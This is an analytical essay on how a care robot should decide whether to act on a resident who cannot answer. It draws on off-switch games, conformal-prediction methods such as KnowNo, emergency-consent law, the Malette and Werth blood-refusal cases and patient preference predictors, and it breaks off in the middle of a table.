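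The first theorem in the paper shows that deferring to a rational human is never worse in expectation, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. But the payoffs don't account for delay. If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by 15, deferring is no longer worthwhile.

The human may also make mistakes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is:

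Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the act, and π′ is how steeply π rises as the act becomes more valuable to her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer if it is very uncertain and she can tell good acts from bad ones, and less if it strongly favours one option and she often overrules it for no good reason.

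A robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, so designers need to balance uncertainty against usefulness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need.

Whether a machine should defer to a human also depends on which of them has more information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a machine that each observe only part of the situation. A machine that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer, and some simple attempts to give it one can backfire. In this model, a robot has no incentive to defer to an operator who sees only its camera feed and knows nothing else about the resident. A company may still want the operator to have the final say, because the robot may be wrong about how much information it has. The company should therefore fit a stop button that works whatever the robot's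 software calculates.

The bigger problem is that the game has only one human, who is both the person affected and the person holding the switch. In the kitchen, the person affected is the resident, who can't answer, and the stranger giving the order may not know or care what she wants. If the stranger knocked her down, "Don't touch her" is hardly evidence that helping her would be bad for her.

### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

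The methods so far need a reasonable estimate of p. Language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so their own estimates may be poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a system called KnowNo that can use a model's confidence scores even when they are inaccurate. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to decide how many options to keep open:

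1. The designers collect example situations and label the correct action in each. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each example, a language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option for "not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The designers record an error score for each example, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
4. They choose a success rate, such as 85%, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. With 400 examples, they take score number 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter setting to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)
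5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. If the score is 0.92, it keeps options with a confidence of 0.08 or more.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the bowls confidences of 0.6 and 0.3, both stay on the list and the robot asks. A worse model would leave more options on the list, so the robot would ask more often, but the guarantee would still hold.

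KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least the chosen proportion of tasks. This depends on four assumptions:

- New situations come from the same distribution as the examples.
- The person gives correct answers.
- The text that the model receives describes the relevant objects accurately.
- The robot can physically carry out the chosen action.

In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the target was for the robot to have the right plan in 85% of trials. It asked for help in 67% of trials and had the right plan in 87%, compared with 62% without help. It completed the task in only 76%, because the arm can fail even when the plan is right.

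*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all situations. If 5% of situations in a care home were emergencies, a robot could get all of them wrong and still reach 85% overall by getting about 89.5% of the rest right. The company would need separate examples and a separate target for emergencies, but it has few emergencies to learn from.

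*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the earlier assumption that the robot can always carry out its plan. The system predicts the results of several possible movements, describes them in words, and adds the option "none of the above". If conformal prediction leaves one movement, the robot makes it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a human to show it how to do the task. This lets a care robot distinguish an unclear instruction, such as which chair to use, from a task it can't do safely, such as lifting a person. The statistical assurance still requires examples that resemble the situations the robot will meet. *AmbiK* (2025) introduces a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks and tests KnowNo and two related methods on it.

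KnowNo also treats every failure alike, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or microwaves a metal bowl. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, goes back to weighing costs. A language model's answers, corrected with past data, produce probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Unsafe" includes instructions from people with no authority to give them. The software then picks the response with the lowest expected loss from this table:

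| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot asks, it adds the reply to its existing information, then either executes the instruction or refuses. Derner fitted the system on household instructions and tested it unchanged in other settings. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for the simpler methods in the main comparison. In two new robot settings, it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly worse. The tests covered decisions about written instructions and involved no robot movement.

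### Probe, authorize, speak

Asking can itself be an intrusion, since a question may wake someone up or interrupt a phone call. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that robots need a separate check before their first social action that is hard to undo, such as a greeting or an uninvited grasp. They call their scheme "probe, authorize, speak" and built it on a humanoid robot that greets people at a doorway. Ten times a second, it goes through three steps:

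1. The robot tracks the people it can see and combines their gaze, speech, approach and time spent nearby into an engagement score.
2. It probes silently. After brief eye contact it turns its head towards the person, and after sustained attention it turns its body. It cannot speak at this stage, and it backs off if the person looks away.
3. It may speak only if the engagement score has reached a threshold and the person has shown sustained attention. The operator can set the threshold higher or lower for a particular place.

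Meng and Cruz demonstrated the scheme by replaying one logged encounter. A robot that used only an engagement threshold would have spoken after about three seconds, while the extra check made theirs wait about ten. The replay doesn't show whether people would prefer the delay. Meng and Cruz have proposed but not run a user study comparing three versions of the robot. They leave reaching and approaching for future work.

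Silent probes, in which the robot waits for eye contact before speaking, would suit a care robot offering tea to a dozing resident. They would fail badly with the unresponsive resident on the kitchen floor, because she would never make eye contact and the robot would never get permission to speak to her. When a robot finds someone on the floor, a lack of response should make it do more.

### Refusal as a cost or a constraint

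A serious problem with weighing W against H is that a large enough H can override a person's right to refuse. Suppose a resident who is awake and has capacity tells the robot not to touch her, although she may be seriously ill. The robot is 99% sure that she means it, so p = 0.01. If W is 20 and H is 5,000, the expected loss is 19.8 for acting and 50 for waiting, so the robot grabs her. If the company raised W to 1,000, the robot would leave her alone, but a large enough increase in H would reverse that decision.

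When H is huge, the rule lets a machine override a person's refusal because of a tiny doubt about whether she meant it. H only counts if she wants the act, so her refusal always wins when p is exactly 0, but a machine that interprets speech is never completely certain.

Derner's table has the same problem. It assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe or unauthorised instruction. If an instruction can only be either clear or one of these, the software executes it when the probability that it's clear exceeds 18/19. The software will therefore act on an instruction that has up to a little over a 5% chance of being unsafe or unauthorised. Raising the penalty to 100 reduces this limit to about 1%.

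Making W infinite would raise the threshold W/(W + H) to 1, so a robot that always has some doubt would never touch anyone, including people who had asked for help.

A better solution is to treat refusal as a constraint, which removes an action from the list before the robot compares costs. Scerri and colleagues added something similar to their assistants after users asked for more control. A user could forbid her Friday from taking a particular action, whatever the expected utility, or require it to take one. For a care robot, the order could be:

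1. Remove every action that the affected person has validly refused, or that the law forbids.
2. If she can answer, remove any action that involves touching her and that she hasn't agreed to, apart from minor contact such as tapping her shoulder.
3. Choose the action with the lowest expected loss from those that remain.

Without the second step, the robot could act on a good guess instead of asking. If it is 99% sure that a resident wants her hair washed, and W, the loss if it is wrong, is 20, the expected loss from starting unasked is 0.2. Asking might cause a loss of 1 because it interrupts her television programme, so the basic rule would have the robot wash her hair without asking.

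Even with constraints, somebody must judge what counts as evidence of a refusal. If the robot accepts any stranger's claim, anyone can stop a resident from getting help, but if it accepts only a signed document from the company's own files, it will override real refusals recorded elsewhere. The company should set this standard before an emergency, and separately for each kind of action. Since nothing backs up the stranger's "Don't touch her", the robot can still consider rolling the resident over, but the possible live cable is still a reason not to touch her.

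## When the law allows action without consent

An unconscious person can't accept or refuse help. If consent were the only defence to battery, a paramedic would commit battery by pressing on the person's chest. Common-law countries avoid this with an emergency exception, which allows urgent action without consent to protect someone's life or health. The exception doesn't by itself oblige anyone to help. It has strict conditions, and the one about refusals is the hardest to apply in the kitchen.

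### The American rule and its drafts

The Third Restatement of Torts calls the exception the emergency doctrine. Simons quotes a 2017 draft, under which someone who touches or confines another person is not liable if he meets four conditions:

1. He acts to prevent or reduce a risk to her life or health.
2. He reasonably believes that the act is necessary for this, and that the risk substantially outweighs her interest in avoiding the act.
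3. He reasonably believes that he must act immediately, before it is practicable to get consent from her or from someone entitled to consent for her.
4. He has no reason to believe that she would have refused if she'd had the chance.

This was section 18 in 2017 and section 17 by 2019. Geisinger's summary of the 2019 version is much the same but omits the word "substantially", so the need only has to outweigh the intrusion, though that may just be his shorthand. The American Law Institute says its members ran out of time to consider section 17 at their 2019 meeting and approved it in 2021. Their approval allowed later edits, so a care company's lawyers should take the exact wording from the official volume, not from either draft.

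### Purpose and proportion

If the robot rolls the resident onto her side to keep her airway clear, it is acting to protect her life. If it drags her aside because she is blocking the way to the fridge, it isn't, even if the dragging happens to help her breathe. (Whether a machine can have a purpose or a reasonable belief at all is a separate problem.)

The act may injure the person if the risk to them is much worse than the injury. In one of Simons's examples, a pedestrian stops in the road to read a text message. Somebody sees a car about to hit him and tackles him, breaking his arm. The rescuer is not liable. Chest compressions on a woman whose heart has stopped pass the test for the same reason. They fail it if she is breathing normally, because then they reduce no risk. Carrying her upstairs to bed also fails, since it could hurt her and she can wait for the ambulance on the floor.

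American states differ on how serious the risk must be. The narrowest definition of an emergency requires a threat to "life or limb", according to the LSU Law Center, while many states also include serious permanent injury. A company with robots in several states would be safest programming the narrowest definition into every robot. That definition should still let the robot act in the kitchen, where the resident may be dying, but it would stop a robot from counting a sprained wrist as an emergency.

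### No time to obtain consent

Courts apply the word "immediately" strictly. Geisinger cites a Louisiana case, *Rogers v. Lumbermens*, in which the court refused to apply the exception to a "precautionary measure". He also cites a Kentucky case, *Vitale v. Henchey*, in which a doctor was liable for battery after operating without consent when there was no emergency.

If the resident's heart has stopped, nobody can get consent in time. The remote operator hasn't answered, but the operator's approval wouldn't count as consent, because the operator has authority over the robot but no right to consent on the resident's behalf. The operator might still help in other ways, such as by knowing of a relative with legal power over her care. If the resident were breathing steadily and the company had that relative's number, the robot should call the relative before doing anything that could wait.

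The emergency can also end while the robot is working. Suppose it has rolled the resident onto her side and she opens her eyes and answers to her name. The robot can now ask her, so it needs her agreement before it does anything else to her.

### No reason to believe she would refuse

The 2017 draft requires only that the actor have no reason to expect a refusal. The stricter version in Prosser and Keeton's textbook on torts, which the Ontario Court of Appeal quotes in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), requires that a reasonable person would consent and that this patient probably would too. When nobody knows anything about the patient, the two versions give the same answer, because most people want to survive. They can give different answers when there is some evidence that the patient would consent and some that the patient would refuse.

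Neither version matches the loss calculation described earlier. With the losses in that example, the robot should roll the resident over whenever the chance that she wants it exceeds 20%. At 30%, the robot would act under that calculation, but the textbook rule forbids it because she probably doesn't want to be rolled over. This is another reason for a controller to apply the legal limits before it compares losses.

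The general rule, according to the LSU Law Center, is that implied consent can never overrule an explicit rejection of care. But a refusal only has this effect if the person has capacity. The LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* describes *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), in which a drunk man arrived at an emergency room after a car accident. The doctor wanted to wash fluid through his abdomen to check for internal bleeding. The man became belligerent and tried to leave, so staff restrained and sedated him and did the test. He sued, and the Rhode Island Supreme Court held that the hospital could rely on the emergency exception. In Simons's similar hypothetical, police officers carry a woman away from her armed husband because she is too drunk to understand their explanation.

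A sober patient can have a stronger claim, even in a worse emergency. In *Shine v. Vega*, an emergency physician had a breathing tube forced down Catherine Shine's throat during a severe asthma attack in 1990. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that an emergency doesn't entitle a doctor to override a refusal by a patient who has the capacity to make the decision.

Treating a patient who struggles can be lawful or can be battery, depending on whether she is judged to have the mental capacity to refuse. Even doctors find that hard to judge, so if a resident is pushing the robot away, it should not decide for itself that she is too confused for her refusal to count. It should let go as soon as that is safe, stay nearby and call someone who can assess her.

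### English law: necessity and best interests

England has a wider rule that covers everyday care as well as emergencies. In *Re F* (1990), the House of Lords considered whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a 36-year-old woman with a severe mental disability. She couldn't consent, and at the time nobody else, including a court, could consent for an adult. The judges held that the operation would be lawful if it was in her best interests.

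Lord Goff based this on necessity, with two requirements. There must be a need to act when it isn't practicable to communicate with the person, and the act must be what a reasonable person would do in her best interests. This covers a passer-by who drags a man out of the path of a car. It also covers a neighbour who looks after somebody following a stroke, which may go on for months. Lord Goff added some limits:

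- An outsider shouldn't step in when someone more suitable is available and willing.
- Nobody may act against the person's known wishes, as far as she was able to form them rationally.
- If she will soon wake up, a surgeon should do only what can't wait until then.

*Re F* also shows the danger of a best-interests rule, which allowed other people to decide that a woman should be sterilised.

Parliament later put much of this into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales. Section 5 protects someone who acts in connection with another person's care or treatment. He must first take reasonable steps to find out whether she lacks capacity for the decision. When he acts, he must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the act is in her best interests. He is then in the same legal position as if she had consented. He remains liable for negligence, so section 5 would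 not excuse a carer who rolled someone over carelessly and broke her arm.

Under the Act, working out someone's best interests involves considering her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values and, where practicable and appropriate, consulting people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare. Section 6 also requires any restraint to be necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm.

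For a care robot, the biggest practical difference between English and American law is in routine work. Washing the hair of a resident with advanced dementia isn't lifesaving, so the American emergency exception doesn't cover it, and the company needs a substitute decision-maker or some other legal basis. In England, section 5 could cover the wash. But that makes it easier for a company to treat her incapacity as permission to decide for her, even about things she can still decide for herself.

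### Uninvited help in civil-law countries

Germany, France and other civil-law countries have inherited a Roman rule called *negotiorum gestio*, which governs people who manage someone else's affairs without being asked. The usual example is a neighbour who mends an absent owner's roof after a storm.

Under sections 677 to 683 of the German Civil Code, the helper must act as the owner's interest requires, considering her actual or presumed wishes. He must tell her as soon as he can, and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. If he should have realised that she didn't want his help, he is liable for the damage it causes even if he worked carefully. If he was averting an urgent danger to her, he is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. If the help suited both her interest and her wishes, she must repay his expenses, which the common law rarely requires.

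The French Civil Code also requires someone who starts managing another person's affairs to continue until that person or a successor can take over. This duty suits robots well. A robot that turns off the water under a resident's leaking sink, for example, should keep dealing with the flooding until the resident can take over.

These rules are meant for volunteers, though. The French rule applies to someone who had no obligation to act, whereas a care company usually has a contract. *Negotiorum gestio* therefore matters most for jobs outside the contract, such as calling a plumber to an absent resident's room. German law covers medical treatment separately in section 630d, which allows treatment that can't wait if nobody can obtain consent in time and the treatment matches the patient's presumed wishes.

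| Rule | Must the need be urgent? | Main test | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American emergency doctrine (2017 draft) | Yes | The risk substantially outweighs the intrusion | Reason to believe she would refuse |
| *Re F* | No | What a reasonable person would do in her best interests | Her known wishes, or a more suitable helper who is willing |
| Mental Capacity Act, section 5 | No | Reasonable belief that she lacks capacity and the act is in her best interests | A valid advance refusal, or a conflicting decision by someone with legal power to decide |
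| German *negotiorum gestio* | No | Her interest and her actual or presumed wishes | Wishes against it that the helper should have recognised |

These rules all give some weight to what the person would want, so they are hard for a helper to apply when a refusal is uncertain.

### Two refusals of blood

On 30 June 1979, a car carrying 57-year-old Georgette Malette hit a truck in Ontario. Her husband died, and she reached hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness. The card was signed, but not dated or witnessed. In it, she refused blood "under any circumstances" but accepted alternatives such as saline.

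Dr David Shulman first gave her fluids that contained no blood. When her blood pressure fell sharply, he transfused her, although he knew about the card. About three hours later, her daughter arrived, objected strongly and signed a document prohibiting transfusions, but he continued them. Mrs Malette recovered well and sued him.

The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and may well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery. Shulman made two main arguments on appeal. He argued first that a refusal counts only if a doctor has explained the risks, which he'd had no chance to do. The Ontario Court of Appeal answered that the card was meant for situations in which nobody could advise her. He also argued that the card might not reflect her current wishes, because she might have left her faith, signed under pressure from her family or forgotten that the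 card was in her purse. The court called these doubts speculative because no evidence supported them. If there had been real evidence that the card did not truly express her wishes, Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

He also complained that doctors risked a lawsuit either way, since a patient's family might sue them for letting her die. The court said that a doctor who honours such a card breaches no duty to the patient or her dependants.

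In *Werth v. Taylor* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals reached the opposite result. About two months before her twins were due, Cindy Werth, also a Jehovah's Witness, signed a hospital form refusing blood. Her husband Donald signed another when she went into labour. After the birth, she kept bleeding from her womb. Dr Cheryl Parsons proposed a minor operation to scrape its lining and asked the couple again about transfusions.

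They refused blood, but Donald and Parsons gave different accounts of the rest of the conversation. Donald testified that he had refused even if Cindy were to die. He also said that Parsons had raised the possibility of her death jokingly and assured them that the operation was routine. Parsons remembered Donald asking, "Do you think it's that bad?" and described his response as wishy-washy. During the operation, Cindy's blood pressure fell rapidly. Dr Michael Taylor, the anaesthesiologist, decided that she needed blood to survive and gave her a transfusion after Parsons told him about her religion. He didn't consult Donald, who he thought was not entitled to decide.

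The Werths sued Taylor for battery. The court dismissed the claim without a trial because Cindy's refusals were neither contemporaneous nor informed. She had made them when death didn't seem a real possibility, and she was unconscious when the decision had to be made.

### Why the two cases came out differently

The facts partly explain the difference. Mrs Malette carried a card refusing blood under any circumstances, on which she stated that she understood the implications. Mrs Werth refused blood before an operation that her doctor had called routine, and her husband's question might have suggested that he would reconsider.

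The courts also started from opposite presumptions. In Ontario, a clear written refusal is binding unless there is evidence against it. The Michigan Court of Appeals required a contemporaneous refusal by a fully informed, competent adult. Mrs Malette would have lost under Michigan's rule because she was unconscious and couldn't refuse at the time. Mrs Werth would have had at least an arguable case under Ontario's, since she had signed a form and confirmed her refusal only hours before the transfusion.

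The Michigan judges called their holding narrow, but taken literally it would make every advance refusal useless once the patient passes out, which is when she needs it. Their underlying worry is more persuasive, because people can agree to a frightening hypothetical without taking it seriously, particularly when a doctor tells them there's no problem. The better response to that worry is to check whether the refusal covers the emergency that actually happened. Legislatures have since given formal documents, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, more definite legal effect, so a care company can't rely on either judgment for the current rule in its own state or province.

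In England, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must now be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Mrs Malette's unwitnessed card would not meet these requirements, but a doctor would still have to consider it as evidence of her wishes when deciding what was in her best interests. The formalities reduce the risk of a forged or casual refusal, but they will also invalidate refusals by people who meant them and didn't know they needed a witness.

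### Altered cards and tattoos

Suppose the robot finds a card like Mrs Malette's in the resident's handbag, but somebody has crossed out the word "no". She has probably changed her mind if she crossed it out herself, but her refusal still stands if a worried relative did it. Under the reasoning in *Malette*, the crossing-out is a reason to doubt that the card still reflects her wishes. That would probably allow emergency treatment unless there was evidence that someone else had made the change.

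English law sensibly makes an advance refusal of treatment easier to withdraw than to extend. A person with capacity can withdraw a refusal without writing anything down, but to extend it to another life-sustaining treatment, she needs a new version that is signed and witnessed. Crossing out "no" can therefore be enough to allow treatment again, but scribbling "or antibiotics" at the bottom isn't enough to refuse them when her life depends on them. If the robot finds an altered card, it should send the operator a picture and not just record that a refusal exists.

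Doctors in Miami described a case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 in which paramedics brought in an unconscious 70-year-old man with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed on his chest, the "Not" underlined, and what looked like his signature below. The doctors at first decided not to honour the tattoo, on the principle that they shouldn't choose an irreversible path while uncertain. They gave him antibiotics and other treatment, and asked for advice from ethics consultants, who told them to honour the tattoo. Staff then found his official Florida do-not-resuscitate order, which matched the tattoo, and he died without resuscitation.

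The doctors had good reason to hesitate. A 2012 report in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* describes another man who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest after losing a bet at poker, but who did want resuscitation.

The principle of avoiding irreversible choices usually favours treatment, because doctors can stop treating a patient but can't revive her after she has died. But whether treatment is reversible depends partly on the patient's values. According to the Ontario judgment, accepting blood meant forfeiting eternal salvation in Mrs Malette's faith. Stopping the transfusion later would not have undone that. The principle is a poor reason to ignore a patient's clear wishes, though it is a good guide when nobody knows what she wanted.

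### What the stranger's words can prove

The robot has no indication that the person in the garden doorway has the right to refuse treatment for the resident. But the emergency exception also depends on what the resident would want, and anyone might know something about that. "Don't touch her" can therefore be evidence of her wishes, even if the person saying it has no authority to command the robot.

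Courts have given limited weight to other people's reports of a patient's wishes. In *Malette*, the judges treated the daughter's objection only as confirmation of her mother's wishes, and declined to decide whether a relative's refusal would count without a card. *Werth* relied on a Pennsylvania case, *In re Estate of Dorone*, about an unconscious 22-year-old Jehovah's Witness who needed blood during brain surgery. His parents refused for him, but the court overrode them, calling their refusal "third party speculation as to what an unconscious patient would want". The robot has much less reason to trust the stranger than that court had to trust the patient's parents.

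The strength of the evidence depends on what the stranger says. Suppose one resident in ten has refused resuscitation. (All of these numbers are invented.) A bystander might say "Don't touch her" 30% of the time if she had refused, and 20% of the time if she hadn't, because people also say this about injured necks, live cables and robots they distrust. Hearing it raises the chance that she refused to:

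(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

That is a small rise from 10%, and hardly a reason to believe that she would refuse. Now suppose the stranger says, "She's signed a refusal of resuscitation, and it's in her bag." A bystander might say this 20% of the time if it were true and 0.5% of the time if it weren't. The chance that she refused is then:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 0.82

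Because the claim is so specific, the robot can no longer assume that she would agree to chest compressions. But it can quickly test the claim by asking the stranger to take out the document and hold it up to the camera.

If she isn't breathing during those few seconds, I would have the robot start compressions once it has ruled out a live cable, and stop if the stranger produces a signed refusal that covers them. Waiting could kill her if the stranger's claim is false, and a stranger who had knocked her down would have a motive to lie. The drawback is that a woman who really did refuse may receive some compressions before the robot stops. An Ontario court might call that battery, because the robot had some reason to expect a refusal, but the Michigan judgment would probably protect the company. The company should get legal advice for each place where it operates, and ask residents about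 their wishes beforehand so that the problem rarely comes up.

Even a genuine refusal may cover less than the stranger's words suggest. Mrs Malette refused blood but not other fluids. A woman who has refused resuscitation hasn't necessarily refused to be rolled onto her side, and she hasn't objected to an ambulance.

### Emergencies that damage property

The robot may also have to damage something to help someone. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts* lists private and public necessity among the defences. Public necessity covers acts that protect the community, such as destroying a house to stop a fire from spreading through a city. According to FindLaw, private necessity usually covers acts that protect oneself, one's property or a small number of people. In its example, a hiker who comes to a cabin in a blizzard can normally stay for as long as the emergency lasts.

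Two American cases about boats set out the main rules. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a storm caught a family sailing on Lake Champlain, and they tied their boat to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity entitled the family to use the dock, so its owner could be liable for the harm caused by untying the boat.

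In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship had finished unloading in Duluth when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but still made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

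Suppose the nearest defibrillator is in another resident's locked bedroom. The necessity doctrine would probably let the robot force the door to fetch it, and *Ploof* suggests that the occupant could be liable if he blocked the robot and the woman died. If the robot breaks the door, the company should pay for it, because the occupant did nothing wrong and gained nothing, and the company can recover the cost through its fees or insurance. Having to pay might lead some companies to make their robots less likely to break doors, but a door costs much less than a claim for letting a resident die.

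The same argument for compensation doesn't apply if the robot breaks the clasp on the unconscious resident's own handbag while looking for a medical card, because the search is meant to help her. Similarly, if compressions break her ribs and the emergency exception applies, the company doesn't owe her damages for battery.

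## Whether a machine may rely on its own prediction of someone's wishes

The emergency exception to consent depends partly on what a resident who can't answer would have said. A care robot that has worked in her house for a year may hold thousands of hours of recordings of her. Software could use them to predict whether she would want chest compressions, and might do so more accurately than her daughter, but she would still not have consented.

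### Consent that nobody gave

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would have given if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Simons quotes, called it "no consent at all". Dworkin was attacking theories that justify laws by what people would have agreed to, but his point also applies to medicine, because consenting is something a person does. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the worry with a thirsty person who has no water and isn't helped by the fact that there would have been water if things had been different.

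Enoch discusses a second objection, that imagined consent adds nothing to the reasons a person would have for giving it. Suppose a doctor gives blood to an unconscious woman because she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed because she wants to go on living and has people she cares about, and those already seem to be good reasons to give her blood.

The second objection is more dangerous for a robot designer. A designer who accepts it might build a machine that ignores the resident's opinion and looks directly for good reasons to act, and the company would then decide which reasons were good.

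Enoch replies that the reasons have to be the patient's own. If an unconscious Christian Scientist would have refused blood, her doctor has a reason to withhold it, even if he thinks her religion is mistaken. He would have the same reason if she were a Jehovah's Witness. In both cases, the patient is deeply committed to refusing.

Enoch then compares the Christian Scientist, who would have refused blood, with a man who would also have refused it, but only because he is afraid of needles. The man may see his fear as a nuisance and wish he could get rid of it. Enoch thinks a doctor may give him the transfusion once he is unconscious. He finds it more troubling to give one to the Christian Scientist, because it goes against something central to who she is, though he leaves open whether it would be wrong overall.

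Simons thinks this distinction has some merit but that the law should ignore it. If the man had signed a form clearly refusing blood, Simons would hold a doctor who transfused him anyway liable for battery.

Simons's rule is better for robots. Some residents will hate the idea of a machine touching them, and even a psychologist could find it hard to tell whether this is a phobia or a conviction about how people should care for each other. If software could discount a refusal by classing it as superficial, it could override almost anyone. Enoch himself accepts that building his distinction into public institutions would raise serious problems.

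### Why a good guess doesn't replace a question

Enoch argues that actual consent protects two things. One is nonalienation, a person's ability to live by her deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, having the last say over certain matters. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it's his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists.

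Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, because a doctor can respect an unconscious patient's deep commitments by doing what she would have agreed to. But if the decision is hers and she is able to make it, what she would have decided in other circumstances doesn't matter, so hypothetical consent can't help with sovereignty.

Enoch takes another example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you correctly predict that he would say yes, you wrong him by taking the book without asking. A robot wrongs a resident in the same way if it washes her hair without asking, on a correct guess that she would agree.

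This supports Simons's warning that even reliable predictions must not replace asking when asking is feasible. He applies the warning to sex as well as medicine.

A machine may therefore rely on its prediction only when the person can't answer in time. Even then, Feinberg's standard also requires that the action prevent a serious loss and that there be overwhelming evidence the person would agree to it. If the resident's heart has stopped, she can't answer and the loss would be serious, but the strength of the evidence depends on the action. Almost anyone would accept being rolled onto their side, but some frail people don't want resuscitation.

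### How often relatives predict correctly

When a patient can't decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. Lawyers call this substituted judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates (usually relatives) tried to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 situations and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

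Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent paper on older couples, describes similar findings. Discussing treatment seems to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, but no more likely to be right.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and claims that relatives are no more reliable than chance. That is hard to reconcile with 68% accuracy, since tossing a coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Always guessing what most patients want is a tougher comparison. If 70% of patients want a treatment, answering "yes" for every patient is right 70% of the time without knowing anything about any of them.

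People also change their minds. According to the same paper, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted. A robot that learned exactly what a resident wanted in the spring could therefore be wrong by autumn.

### Software that predicts preferences

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, an idea with roots going back to 2007. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work:

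1. Researchers survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in various medical situations.
2. They also record each person's age, religion, education, health, general values and relevant experiences.
3. When a patient can't decide, a statistical model compares her with the people in the survey and estimates the probability that she would want a given treatment.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats the common objection that treatment should follow the patient's own values, not what is typical for her race, age or income. The predictor might correctly predict what 78-year-old widows usually choose, but a particular patient may have disagreed with people like her all her life.

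Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a version of patient preference prediction meant to answer this objection. They propose further training a language model on text that the patient wrote or that describes her, making it a kind of "digital psychological twin". As of April 2026, they had not finished a detailed prototype.

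Two of their critics, Starke and Jox, had meanwhile helped develop a similar system using somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its developers reported in *NEJM AI* an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which they described as equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. That is only 2.6 percentage points above the 2006 figure for relatives, and the two figures come from different studies. The result is encouraging for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that software predicts patients' choices better than their families do.

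Earp and colleagues also cite a study that used interviews to personalise a language model. The model predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. The predictions weren't about medical decisions, but Earp and colleagues expect the ability to carry over to medicine. This is plausible, though they agree it needs testing. They also accept that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question.

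These predictors are hard to test on the patients who need them. An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have changed because of her illness. Researchers therefore usually test predictors on people who can still decide, asking them about imaginary situations. The accuracy figures for relatives have the same weakness.

Developers must also decide whether to predict a person's choices or their values. Enoch describes a committed Christian Scientist who, if he were conscious and close to death, would give in to temptation and ask for blood. A model of his choices would recommend the transfusion, while a model of his values might recommend against it. Enoch says he isn't sure which should count. A company may make this decision unknowingly when it chooses its training data.

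### A 70% predictor in an emergency

An accuracy of about 70% could make a robot's decisions worse in the kitchen. Suppose that one resident in ten would refuse chest compressions, and that a predictor is right 70% of the time both for people who would refuse and for people who would accept. (These numbers are illustrative.) Among 1,000 residents:

| | Would refuse | Would accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
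| Predictor says "refuse" | 70 | 270 | 340 |
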